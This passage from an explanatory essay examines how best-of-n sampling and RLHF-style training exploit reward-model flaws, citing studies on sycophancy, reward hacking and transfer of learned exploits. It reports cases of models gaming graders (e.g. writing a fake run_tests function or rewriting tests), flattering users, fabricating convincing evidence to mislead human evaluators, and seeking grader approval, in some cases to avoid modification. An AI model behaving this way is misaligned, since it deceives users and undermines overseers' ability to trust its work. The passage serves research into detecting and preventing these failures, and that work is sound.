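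Ensembles did not prevent any of this. On TL;DR, a policy trained against the average of five reward models still doubled the length of its summaries. Averaging cancels only the errors that the members don't share. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later ensembles that need fewer computing resources because they give one network several output heads or average the parameters of several reward models. Neither change would remove a bias that all the members have.

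Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these five features only during PPO, so we don't know from their results how often best-of-n would have returned a list. They had fine-tuned the base policy on the preferred replies, so it probably produced lists about 8% of the time. At that rate, 93% of prompts would have at least one list among 32 samples. Going from 8% to 50% lists also requires a KL divergence of only 0.61 nats, while best-of-32 can reach 2.5. A best-of-32 test that counted lists should therefore have revealed any strong preference for them.

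*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) supports this. It found that training data with less than 1% biased examples was enough to give a reward model a significant bias toward a format, and that both best-of-n sampling and online iterative DPO could easily exploit such biases. In each round of online iterative DPO, the current policy writes new responses, a reward model picks the better ones, and the policy trains on those comparisons. Because the policy supplies its own training examples, a format can become more common from round to round, as it can under PPO. Ordinary models already use bold text and lists often, so best-of-n can apparently give adequate warning that training would exploit a bias toward them, though it may not predict how common they will become.

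### Sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured sycophancy under both methods. They used the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. This reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and an AI system's judgements of harmlessness. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 32 responses per prompt. For reinforcement learning, they tested the policy at several points during Claude 2's training.

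They measured sycophancy in three ways:

- Feedback sycophancy is the difference in how often the model's comments on a text become more positive when the user claims to like the text and when the user claims to dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy when the user tentatively suggests an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the model analyses a famous poem under the wrong poet's name, supplied by the user, without mentioning the right one.

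Best-of-n reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. During reinforcement learning against the same reward model, mimicry sycophancy instead increased, as did feedback sycophancy.

A trained habit could explain this. In best-of-n, the reward model scores responses to the poem question, and it may well give a higher score to a response that names the right poet. In reinforcement learning, it scores responses to the training prompts, few of which are likely to involve a misattributed poem. If agreeing with the user earns more reward on average across those prompts, the policy may learn to agree in general, including about poems. Drawing more samples on the poem questions would not reveal the problem, because the reward model's errors would be in its scores on other prompts.

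But this is only a hypothesis, and the experiment has a serious confound. The best-of-n samples came from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, not from the model that Claude 2's reinforcement learning started with. Selection might have reduced mimicry in one model and increased it in the other. Sharma and colleagues also followed the training of an older 52-billion-parameter model against its own reward model. Feedback and answer sycophancy increased, and mimicry had no clear trend. The type of sycophancy that grows seems to depend on the details of the run, which makes a simple explanation difficult.

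The reward model did not strongly favor sycophantic responses. Adding a request for truthfulness to the conversation before scoring it made best-of-n return less sycophantic responses than it did with the unmodified conversation. So the reward model penalized sycophancy less than it could have, which is a less serious fault than rewarding it in every case.

In a further test, they made sycophantic responses common by instructing the helpful-only model to agree convincingly with users' misconceptions, then drew 4,096 responses to each one. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal selector that always preferred truthful responses would still have returned a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because in those cases no sample was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model returned one about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the reward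 model scored a sycophantic one highest. Best-of-n can reveal a lot about a fault if the base policy displays it often enough, and changing the prompt is one way to make that happen.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three families of open models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) and found that most of it arose in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with preference training playing a secondary role. Sharma and colleagues had also observed that sycophancy was present when reinforcement learning began. However, the preference stage in all these open models used DPO or a similar method on recorded comparisons, so the results don't show what effect PPO would have had. If sycophancy is already common in the base policy, best-of-n can easily find sycophantic responses.

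*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) takes a more theoretical approach. It defines a policy's sycophancy over prompts that convey a false belief, and treats KL-regularized training and best-of-n as two ways of optimizing the same learned reward, which helps in comparing their targets. The ideal solution to the regularized objective is separate for each prompt, so predicting a spillover from training prompts to poems would need an additional assumption about how the network generalizes.

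### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

In most of these comparisons, reinforcement learning pursues a different target from best-of-n, moves further from the base policy and learns across prompts, so the effects of these differences are hard to separate. Distillation removes much of this problem. It trains a policy to produce the responses that best-of-n would have returned, so that users get a similar result from a single draw. Since the target is the best-of-n distribution itself, a persistent difference between the two must come from the learning.

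Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) both take this approach. The objective is closely related to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. As before, let F be the probability that one draw from the base policy π₀ scores no higher than response y. If ties are negligible, best-of-n returns y with probability n·F^(n−1)·π₀(y | x). The KL divergence of a trained policy π from this target is

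KL(π ‖ π₀) − (n − 1) · average of log F − log n,

where the average runs over responses from π. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the average of log F with a KL penalty of strength 1/(n − 1). The policy is still doing KL-regularized reinforcement learning, but its reward is now the logarithm of a response's rank among the base policy's responses, and no longer the raw score.

This changes which faults are dangerous. A response that beats 99% of the base policy's responses has a log F of −0.01, and the best possible response has a log F of 0, so a fault that adds 10,000 undeserved points can gain the policy barely more than a narrow win would. A half-point bonus for a closing offer is still worth having, because it moves ordinary responses above many of the base policy's responses.

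The error split suggests how a student policy's gain would differ from its teacher's. In that invented example, the teacher, best-of-16, gained 0.88 points from real quality, 0.18 from shared error and 0.71 from idiosyncratic error. Suppose the student exactly reproduces the features that carry over to new prompts, and nothing else. On new prompts it would keep 0.35 points of the quality gain, all 0.18 points of shared error and none of the idiosyncratic error. Its proxy reward would be much lower than the teacher's, but shared error would make up a third of its gain, compared with a tenth of the teacher's. A reader would see less random nonsense in its answers and proportionately more of the recurring habits that the reward model overrates.

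One can test this by measuring how often an exploit appears on held-out prompts in responses from the base policy, from best-of-n selection and from the distilled policy. If selection raises the rate of closing offers from 10% to 40% and the distilled policy also makes them 40% of the time, training has reproduced the effect of selection without adding to it. A rate of 60% would mean that training had amplified the exploit. False dates and other prompt-specific exploits should fall back toward their base rate in the distilled policy. Sessa and colleagues report that Gemma models trained with BOND did better on several benchmarks than models trained with other RLHF algorithms, but an average benchmark score measures overall quality and would not distinguish these cases.

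BOND minimizes a mixture of two KL divergences. One, averaged over best-of-n's responses, pushes the policy to cover everything that best-of-n returns. The other, averaged over the policy's own responses, lets it concentrate on a few kinds of response. A policy that does so could use a common exploit more often than best-of-n does, even if its training never used raw reward scores.

BOND also repeatedly replaces the policy it selects from, called the anchor, with a more recent version. The best of two draws from a best-of-m distribution is the best of 2m draws from the original policy. If each round distilled best-of-2 perfectly, ten rounds would produce best-of-1,024 and 17 rounds would produce best-of-131,072. The factor-n limit on how much selection can raise an exploit's probability would then double with every round. An exploit with a base rate of 0.00001 could reach about 1% after ten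 rounds and 73% after 17, even though no round compares more than two responses. Distillation with a fixed anchor is therefore a cleaner test of what learning adds to a given search, because a moving anchor keeps making the search stronger.

### How many samples a trained model is worth

Another way to compare the methods is to count how many base-model samples it takes to match one sample from the trained model. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, calls this number the exchange rate and measures it for image generators. The trained model is a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that its developers had optimized with a form of GRPO. Its reward came from an object detector that checks whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions. The detector is not a learned model of human preference, so the study provides no evidence about flattery or verbosity.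 But the study does separate what best-of-n search can find from what training stores in the weights, and people checked many of the images.

On 398 prompts not used in training, a single image from the trained model was correct 68.0% of the time, compared with 41.2% for a single image from the base model. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it. With a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, it took 7.5 base images to match one trained image. With the practical pickers that Bhatnagar tried on these prompts, even 32 base images were not enough.

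One of those practical pickers was the reward from training. On the 258 prompts whose objects the detector knew, the results were:

| Method | Correct images |
|---|---|
| One base image | 27.2% |
| Best-of-16, selected by the training reward | 43.2% |
| One image from the trained model | 54.6% |
| Best-of-16, selected by a perfect picker | 67.0% |

The base model had often drawn a correct image that did not get the highest reward. The trained model did better with a single image, although it had learned from the same imperfect reward. One possible explanation is that many of the detector's errors are specific to one image and so average out in training. Another is that one of the judges was itself a detector and was more likely to recognize a correct image if it came from the trained model.

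In a second task, by contrast, the model had to draw a specified text, and the reward came from a text-recognition program that was given the correct text. With this reward selecting the best image, the base model matched the trained one at 5.6 images. How well a reward selects apparently depends on how often it is wrong about individual outputs, so an exchange rate between sampling and training measured for one reward shouldn't be applied to another.

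The answer also depended on the kind of prompt. About a fifth of the 398 prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. For these prompts, a person looking through eight images from the base model found a correct one 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. On the remaining prompts, about three base images were enough to match one trained image. The relation "left of" is the same whatever the objects are, so a model that learns it from one set of prompts can use it on others. Although this is a skill rather than an exploit, training could store an equally general exploit in the same way.

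Bhatnagar then counted the prompts that only one model could solve in up to 128 tries. The trained model alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3 (5 after the labellers agreed on rules for a few disputed cases). With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of the 20, so for those prompts training had made a rare success common. Most of the other ten asked for a position together with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. The base model might still solve these occasionally, since finding no success in 1,024 tries is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and the judges may have missed a few correct images.

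If an undesirable feature had the same history, a best-of-128 test would have missed it on all 20 prompts, and a best-of-1,024 test would have missed it on half of them. A developer who saw the feature in the trained model might conclude that training had created it, even though the base model already produced it once in several hundred samples on some prompts.

Training raised the odds of success sixfold on average, but the gains varied widely between prompts, and 69% of that variation is not due to sampling noise. The gains were larger where the base model was weaker. The ideal solution to the regularized objective would not predict this unevenness. If training had only multiplied the probability of every high-reward image by the same constant, the odds of success would have grown about equally on all prompts.

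The human checks also found different kinds of error under the two methods. By human judgment, best-of-16 with a vision-language model as the picker scored 5.5 percentage points below a single image from the trained model. On the same images, the gap was 10.8 points under the detector-based judge and zero under a vision-language judge. The detector-based judge was similar to the training reward, and it failed more of the base model's correct images than of the trained model's. The vision-language judge was similar to the picker, and it passed 34.7% of the wrong images that best-of-16 had selected, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. The picker had ranked each selected image above 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to be wrong in ways that such a model misses.

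## Tests of whether a learned exploit transfers to new prompts

Most of the habits researchers have measured during training, such as the longer answers in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, appeared on prompts similar to the training prompts. New prompts can differ from these in several ways, and a habit that persists after one kind of change may not persist after another.

Suppose training has taught a policy to end its answers about cooking with an offer of further help. It might also do this:

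- on a cooking question that was not in the training set
- under a different system prompt (the instructions that a developer places before the user's message), such as one telling it to talk like a terse detective
- on a different task, such as writing a news report

Transfer could go further and include exploits that training never rewarded. For example, the policy might start to flatter users because the reward model overrates flattery. A stored habit of making offers couldn't produce this, so the policy would have to have learned to favour whatever the reward model scores highly.

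### New prompts of the same kind

If a training run uses each prompt only once, memorizing answers does not increase a policy's reward, and any habit that appears on held-out prompts must have spread through the shared parameters. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, each used once and mostly about the model itself. Zhong asked the model to rate each of its answers from 0 to 9, gave it no criteria, and used the rating as the reward. Zhong did 60 runs, in two groups of 30 that differed in the wording of the rating request. Every 50 steps, the model answered 62 held-out prompts.

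All 60 runs started from the same model and used the prompts in the same order, but each produced a somewhat different model. Some of the trained models claimed to have human-like feelings, one wrote like a Party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated word salad. One began announcing that its answer was a complete draft worth 10 out of 10, which Zhong counts as reward hacking. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while the trained models gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

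The shared-logit model would predict some of this variety. If several rare habits would each raise the score, the one that the policy happens to sample first becomes more likely on every later prompt. GRPO may then preserve that habit, because once nearly every answer earns a 9, the 16 answers to a prompt no longer differ in reward and there is no pressure to change. Zhong didn't test this explanation.

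The experiment probably exaggerates how much RLHF runs differ. A reward model in RLHF stays fixed, while here the rater was the policy itself, so its ratings could drift along with its answers. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test the effect of most design choices. There is also a confound in the claims about feelings, because many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question. (That is a general habit too, though a duller one than a new personality.)

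Still, one run is a small sample, and Li, Pandey and Chen's runs also varied widely even though their verifier was fixed. If someone trains a policy once and doesn't find a habit, they have learned only that this run didn't produce it.

### Other system prompts

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why some learned behaviours remain limited to the system prompt used in training while others spread to other prompts. They fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two starting models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, with no reward, so the results concern how a behaviour generalizes once learned, not whether a reward would have produced it.

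The behaviours were mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, agreeing with a user about a greatest common divisor, and cheating on tests of code. (The goblins refer to an episode in which creature words spread through ChatGPT.) The researchers tested each model under its own system prompt and under the others, and defined the narrowness of the behaviour as

Δ = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts,

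leaving out any prompt that asks for the behaviour. For reasoning length they used a percentage reduction in place of a rate. A value near zero means that the behaviour spread evenly, provided that the model learned it in the first place.

They expected narrowness to depend on how unusual the training prompt was. To measure how unusual each system prompt was before any fine-tuning, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model under that prompt and averaged its internal activations at the last input token. They then calculated the cosine distance between this average and the one for no system prompt, which they take to represent the model's default persona. This distance is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction.

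Behaviours spread less when they were learned under prompts farther from the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The abstract uses "similarity" where the results use "distance", which reverses the finding.) Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in narrowness that distance accounts for, roughly half in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues present distance as a way to compare how well different training prompts will confine a behaviour, not to estimate how far any one behaviour will spread.

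How far a learned behavior transfers can depend heavily on the training prompt. After Qwen was trained to mention goblins under three persona prompts, it mentioned them in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the figures were 56.0% and 39.4%. Cheating on code, trained under that same generic prompt, transferred fully, with rates of 69.0% under the training prompt and 69.5% under others.

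The common-divisor task also tests transfer from correct to incorrect user answers. In every demonstration, the user proposed the right answer and the assistant praised it, but in the test the user was always wrong. Models trained under the three persona prompts still confirmed the wrong answer 67.1% of the time under the training prompt and 46.1% of the time under other prompts. The demonstrations were consistent with either checking the answer before agreeing or agreeing without checking, and the models often did the latter. Audits of reward models suggested that a policy could learn to endorse whatever the user proposes, and one thousand examples were enough to teach these models something close to that rule.

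A further experiment tested which part of the input the behaviour depends on. While a trained model read a prompt, the researchers replaced its activations at one layer with those of the untrained model, either at the system prompt tokens or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are identical in every conversation. Models with narrow behaviours lost more of them when the replacement was at the system prompt, while models with broad behaviours lost more when it was at the reply markers. In a model trained to cheat under the helpful-assistant prompt, replacing the activations at the reply markers in a single middle layer cut cheating from 72% to 46%. These results roughly fit the shared-logit model, since a behaviour attached to tokens that occur in every conversation can appear in every conversation.

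### Earlier training widens later habits

A base policy's earlier training also affects how far a new habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen without a system prompt to mention goblins, then continued that training under a persona prompt.

| Training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
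| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, training under a persona prompt barely affected other contexts, but after the earlier stage it raised the rate in those contexts by more than 20 points. Even an unrelated first stage, training on goblins, reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy from 20.7 points to 7.4. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, a base policy that already flatters a little in ordinary conversation could become more flattering everywhere because of rewards in one specialized setting.

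The researchers attribute the wider spread to the first stage moving the persona closer to the default, but the direct test of that claim gave mixed results. They trained the model to respond to web text under a "nerdy, playful" mentor prompt as it would with no prompt, which cut the persona's distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. The narrowness of behaviors learned afterward fell from 18.5 points to about zero for cheating and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblin mentions. A control that used two unrelated personas left the distance almost unchanged, yet the narrowness of sycophancy still fell, to 16.9, while that of cheating rose to 26.0. So extra fine-tuning of any kind seems to have some effect, and closeness to the default can't be the only factor.

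The theory implies that these behaviours spread farthest when a model is trained under generic system prompts or none, which is how developers who want a general assistant will naturally run RLHF. Later instructions may not undo them. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to accept harmful requests and then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2%, compared with none before fine-tuning.

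### A reinforcement learning run under one prompt

Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment, but with one training prompt instead of 15, so it can't show whether distance from the default predicts narrowness when the training signal is a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems under a system prompt describing an expert Python programmer. Each problem stated that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model wrote its own version of this function, even an empty one, the flawed grader gave it the same reward as a correct program, as long as the function ran without an error.

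The table gives results on 150 held-out problems. Accuracy is measured under the programmer prompt, and the other columns show how often the model cheated under each system prompt. The trained models' figures are averages over three seeds.

| | Accuracy | Programmer | No system prompt | Helpful assistant | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
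| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% | 41.8% | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the loophole explained and allowed | 39.1% | 42.7% | 23.3% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary GRPO made cheating about equally common under every prompt, including the one that forbade it. No demonstrations had taught the model this trick. The starting model never used it on 150 problems under any of the four prompts, though its base rate could still have been up to about 0.5%. Even at that rate, best-of-16 could have returned a fake test on at most 8% of problems. If the rate was much lower, a team that tested the grader by sampling would probably have found nothing wrong.

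The researchers' own method, persona-preserving regularization, is meant to leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. It adds a KL penalty measured on responses written with no system prompt, while the reward still comes only from responses under the programmer prompt. Cheating fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% (one response in 450).

Cheating also disappeared under the programmer prompt, which is a little surprising because the penalty doesn't apply there. A policy able to separate the two contexts would score best by cheating only under the programmer prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made cheating less likely in all contexts, so training had fewer chances to sample and reinforce it. If so, the method works because the contexts share parameters and because the policy didn't find the exploit within 200 updates. It might still find it in a longer run. With the weakest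 penalty, the model still cheated on 7.6% of problems when given a prompt with a description of the loophole and an invitation to use it.

An ordinary KL penalty, measured under the training prompt, removed cheating just as thoroughly, but accuracy stayed within three points of the starting model's under every system prompt. The new method's accuracy advantage is less certain than its effect on cheating. Under the programmer prompt, that advantage was 3.5 points, and the new method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across three seeds.

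The method also worked in supervised fine-tuning, where it confined the behaviour to the training prompt rather than preventing it. When Qwen learned to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, the method reduced its rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. Llama's cheating was harder to contain and still appeared in 24.5% of cases under other prompts.

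### Other tasks

A policy that fakes the tests in one set of programming problems may have learned a trick for those problems or a wider tendency to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment to tell these apart. Each problem gives the model some numbers and a target, and asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using every number once. The model receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the proxy reward if the returned test passes. The true reward depends on the original puzzle and is not used in training. A model can cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

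Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly on these puzzles with reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever cheated, but several started to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat.

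When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. A few demonstrations had apparently made the exploit common enough to turn up during training. They also influenced which exploit the model learned. With the demonstrations included, the 7-billion-parameter model cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating on its own, always changed the target.

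Khalifa and colleagues tested transfer by giving the trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They showed the model up to three of the tests for each problem and hid the rest. Another language model flagged solutions that exploited the visible tests, for example by returning the expected outputs without computing them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the three models ended between 10% and 14%. The flags agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increases on HumanEval are too large for flagging errors to explain.

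The models had learned to rewrite a test, but on the new tasks they wrote answers to fit the tests they could see. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a disposition to exploit rewards rather than a particular technique. That may be right, but the new tasks kept much of the old setting. The HumanEval prompt again presented two files, asked for edited versions of both, and told the model that it would be rewarded only if the test passed. It is unknown how much of the cheating would remain if the prompt only asked for a function.

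Training with a penalty for each detected hack provides better evidence that rewarding the cheating caused the transfer. At the largest penalty, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that were flagged fell on the other tasks too, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. General damage from reinforcement learning wouldn't easily explain that drop.

The same study also made the exploit depend on the prompt. During training, Khalifa and colleagues added a note explaining that the test could be overwritten, and they removed it afterwards. Two models cheated on nearly every puzzle with the note and hardly at all without it. This technique, known as inoculation prompting, may work because a model that cheats when invited is following instructions, so rewarding it does little to change its behavior without the invitation. The technique is not dependable, since models trained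 with it in the fourth row of the table above still cheated on 23% to 45% of problems after the invitation was removed. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and neither experiment explains why the results differ.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on many other graded tasks. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it normally refused by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible in its environment. The learned behavior therefore seemed to depend on signs of grading. The effects of narrow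 training are not always limited in this way. The same article describes how Evans and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code, and it then recommended taking random expired medicines.

### From code tests to preference rewards

These experiments are only indirect evidence about closing offers, length and flattery. Khalifa and colleagues say their environment does not cover natural-language reward models, and there are several reasons to think the two cases differ.

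A fake test earns full reward for a failed attempt, while a closing offer adds only a small bonus. Once a model has sampled a fake test, it should therefore learn that exploit faster than it would learn to add closing offers, so a coding run of 200 updates may not indicate how long a stylistic habit would take to learn.

The prompt also describes the loophole, or nearly does, by naming the grading function or including the test file. Pretraining data contains a lot of discussion of tests and how people cheat on them, so the model may need very little reward to connect the tests in the prompt with ways of cheating on them. By contrast, a user's question about butter contains no information about a reward model overrating lists, so the policy can only learn this through many small differences in score.

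Some exploits can also spread more widely than others. A model can fake a test only where there is one, but it can add a closing offer to almost any response. The boundary in the Anthropic study would do little to contain such a habit. Ordinary users will seldom see cheating that is tied to signs of grading, but RLHF training prompts are ordinary conversation, so a habit tied to the look of those prompts would appear in ordinary use. Results from code may therefore understate how widely a stylistic exploit can spread.

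They may also overstate how readily a policy moves from one exploit to another. People call both rewriting a test and memorizing its expected outputs cheating, so a model trained on human text has probably learned to associate them. Length and flattery have little in common except that some reward models overrate both, so a policy that learns to exploit one may be less likely to move to the other.

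A more direct test would be to train a policy against a learned reward model under a single system prompt, then count words, lists and hedges under 15 others, using Zhao and colleagues' measure of narrowness. This would not be hard to set up, but none of the experiments above did it. Lamparth and colleagues came closest, by training policies on general instructions and testing them on trivia.

### Features that training never rewarded

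The widest form of transfer requires a policy to exploit a feature that it was never rewarded for. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried to build a model that does this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about a range of biases in reward models, trained it to exploit some of them, and held others out. If the model had learned to do what reward models favour, rather than just a set of habits, it should also act on the held-out biases, which it had only been told about.

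Anthropic later replicated this model using the same three training stages, and concluded from generalization tests that the replica had internalized the objective. Attempts to expose the objective through conversation alone failed. This establishes that a language model can treat "reward models like this" as a reason to do something. But the researchers supplied the information about the biases and then trained the model to use it. A policy in ordinary RLHF would have to infer from its scores what the reward model scores highly, or already know it from pretraining. It would also have to adopt the general aim without anyone intending it.

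It is harder to find out whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces such an aim. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader might be a reward model in training, a scoring system in a test or a monitor after release. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. OpenAI compares the problem to an X-ray classifier that learned to recognize which hospital took the picture instead of the signs of disease. The classifier's answers looked right as long as the hospital and the disease were correlated.

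If the grader rewards helpful answers, a model that aims to help and a reward-seeker, which aims to please the grader, will give the same answers. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint project with OpenAI, separates them by changing what the model believes. The researchers fine-tune the model on synthetic documents that describe conflicting preferences held by its grader and another authority, such as users or the law. They then look at whose preferences the model follows. They repeat this from several checkpoints of a single reinforcement learning run, so they can trace any change in the balance between grader and user to the amount of earlier training.

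A policy that has learned closing offers as an amortized exploit will keep making them after reading that its grader now scores them lower, at least until further training changes this behavior, whereas a reward-seeker would stop. A reward-seeker could also read about a new exploit and immediately use it on every prompt, without having sampled it or been rewarded for it, so the feature's base rate in earlier responses would not limit its adoption. The exploits it used would depend on what it had come to believe, so neither best-of-n sampling nor a count of features during training would predict them.

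The evidence that reinforcement learning has this effect is unsettled. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result during a course on AI safety research and did not find the effect. The replication used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The null result would mean little if the synthetic documents had not changed the model's beliefs, which others can check because vigji released the code, the documents and every test output.

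One failed replication in one family of models doesn't refute the original finding. Olmo 3 may have had a different amount of reinforcement learning from the model that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied, or tasks that gave it less reason to attend to the grader. But the failed replication is evidence against the view that any such training will produce reward-seeking. Both experiments used verifiable rewards. A reward model trained on human preferences scores nearly every kind of conversation, and its faults are harder to describe in a document. It isn't obvious whether these differences would make a policy more or less likely to learn about its grader.

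## Whether the learned habits also win over human judges

A reward model learns from people's choices, so it picks up some of their mistakes. In the earlier question about the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, a careful judge would reject the date 1829, but a judge with only a minute might prefer a fluent paragraph built around that date to a bare "1830". If the reward model learned from hurried judges, a policy that writes such paragraphs will get high ratings from both the reward model and the judges. A human evaluation will then show no gap between proxy and gold reward, because the gold reward is those judges' opinion.

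In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the reward that training optimizes, the ratings that people give under time pressure, and actual correctness. If a habit raises only the reward, developers can notice it by reading a few outputs. If it also raises the ratings, it looks like progress, and developers have to measure correctness to find the fault. Earlier studies cited in the paper give some reason to expect that habits can raise both, since people often approved flawed responses that were assertive, sycophantic or verbose.

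### Evaluators with a time limit

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, the policy picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the policy writes a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

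The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For question answering, the task-specific reward came from a model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the general reward came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

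| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In programming, the error rate rose by almost exactly as much as approval, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, errors rose by much more than approval, which implies that evaluators also rejected more correct answers than before, and that training had not simply made every argument more persuasive. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

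Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. They also did not know which model had produced an output. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the policy was trained. However, the programming result rests on only ten people and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

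As a control, the researchers also trained policies with correctness as the reward. Accuracy went up, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. They conclude that the other policies learned to exploit human weaknesses because their reward was flawed. For question answering, this comparison changes two things at once, because the correctness reward ignored the argument. Evaluators often found the resulting arguments unconvincing and chose "not sure", which counted as disapproval.

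### What made the wrong answers convincing

The base policy already fabricated evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its fabricated evidence supported the chosen answer better, and its selective quotations were harder to catch even with the passage at hand. The trained policy also made subtler errors of reasoning and defended one answer throughout, whereas the base policy might begin by defending one answer and end up defending the other.

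Wrong programs changed similarly after training. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs tended to pass the tests evaluators wrote. They also had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. For one problem, the trained policy's wrong program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The base policy's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

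These are amortized exploits, though less mechanical than a closing offer. A consistent argument or a program that handles easy inputs helps on many prompts, and the evaluators' tests were not part of training. In programming, the transfer to people is less surprising than it looks, because the reward was designed to imitate how pilot evaluators tested code. The study did not include best-of-n, but the base policy already fabricated evidence, so a modest search against the same reward model would probably have found some convincing fabrications too.

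### Training without the passage

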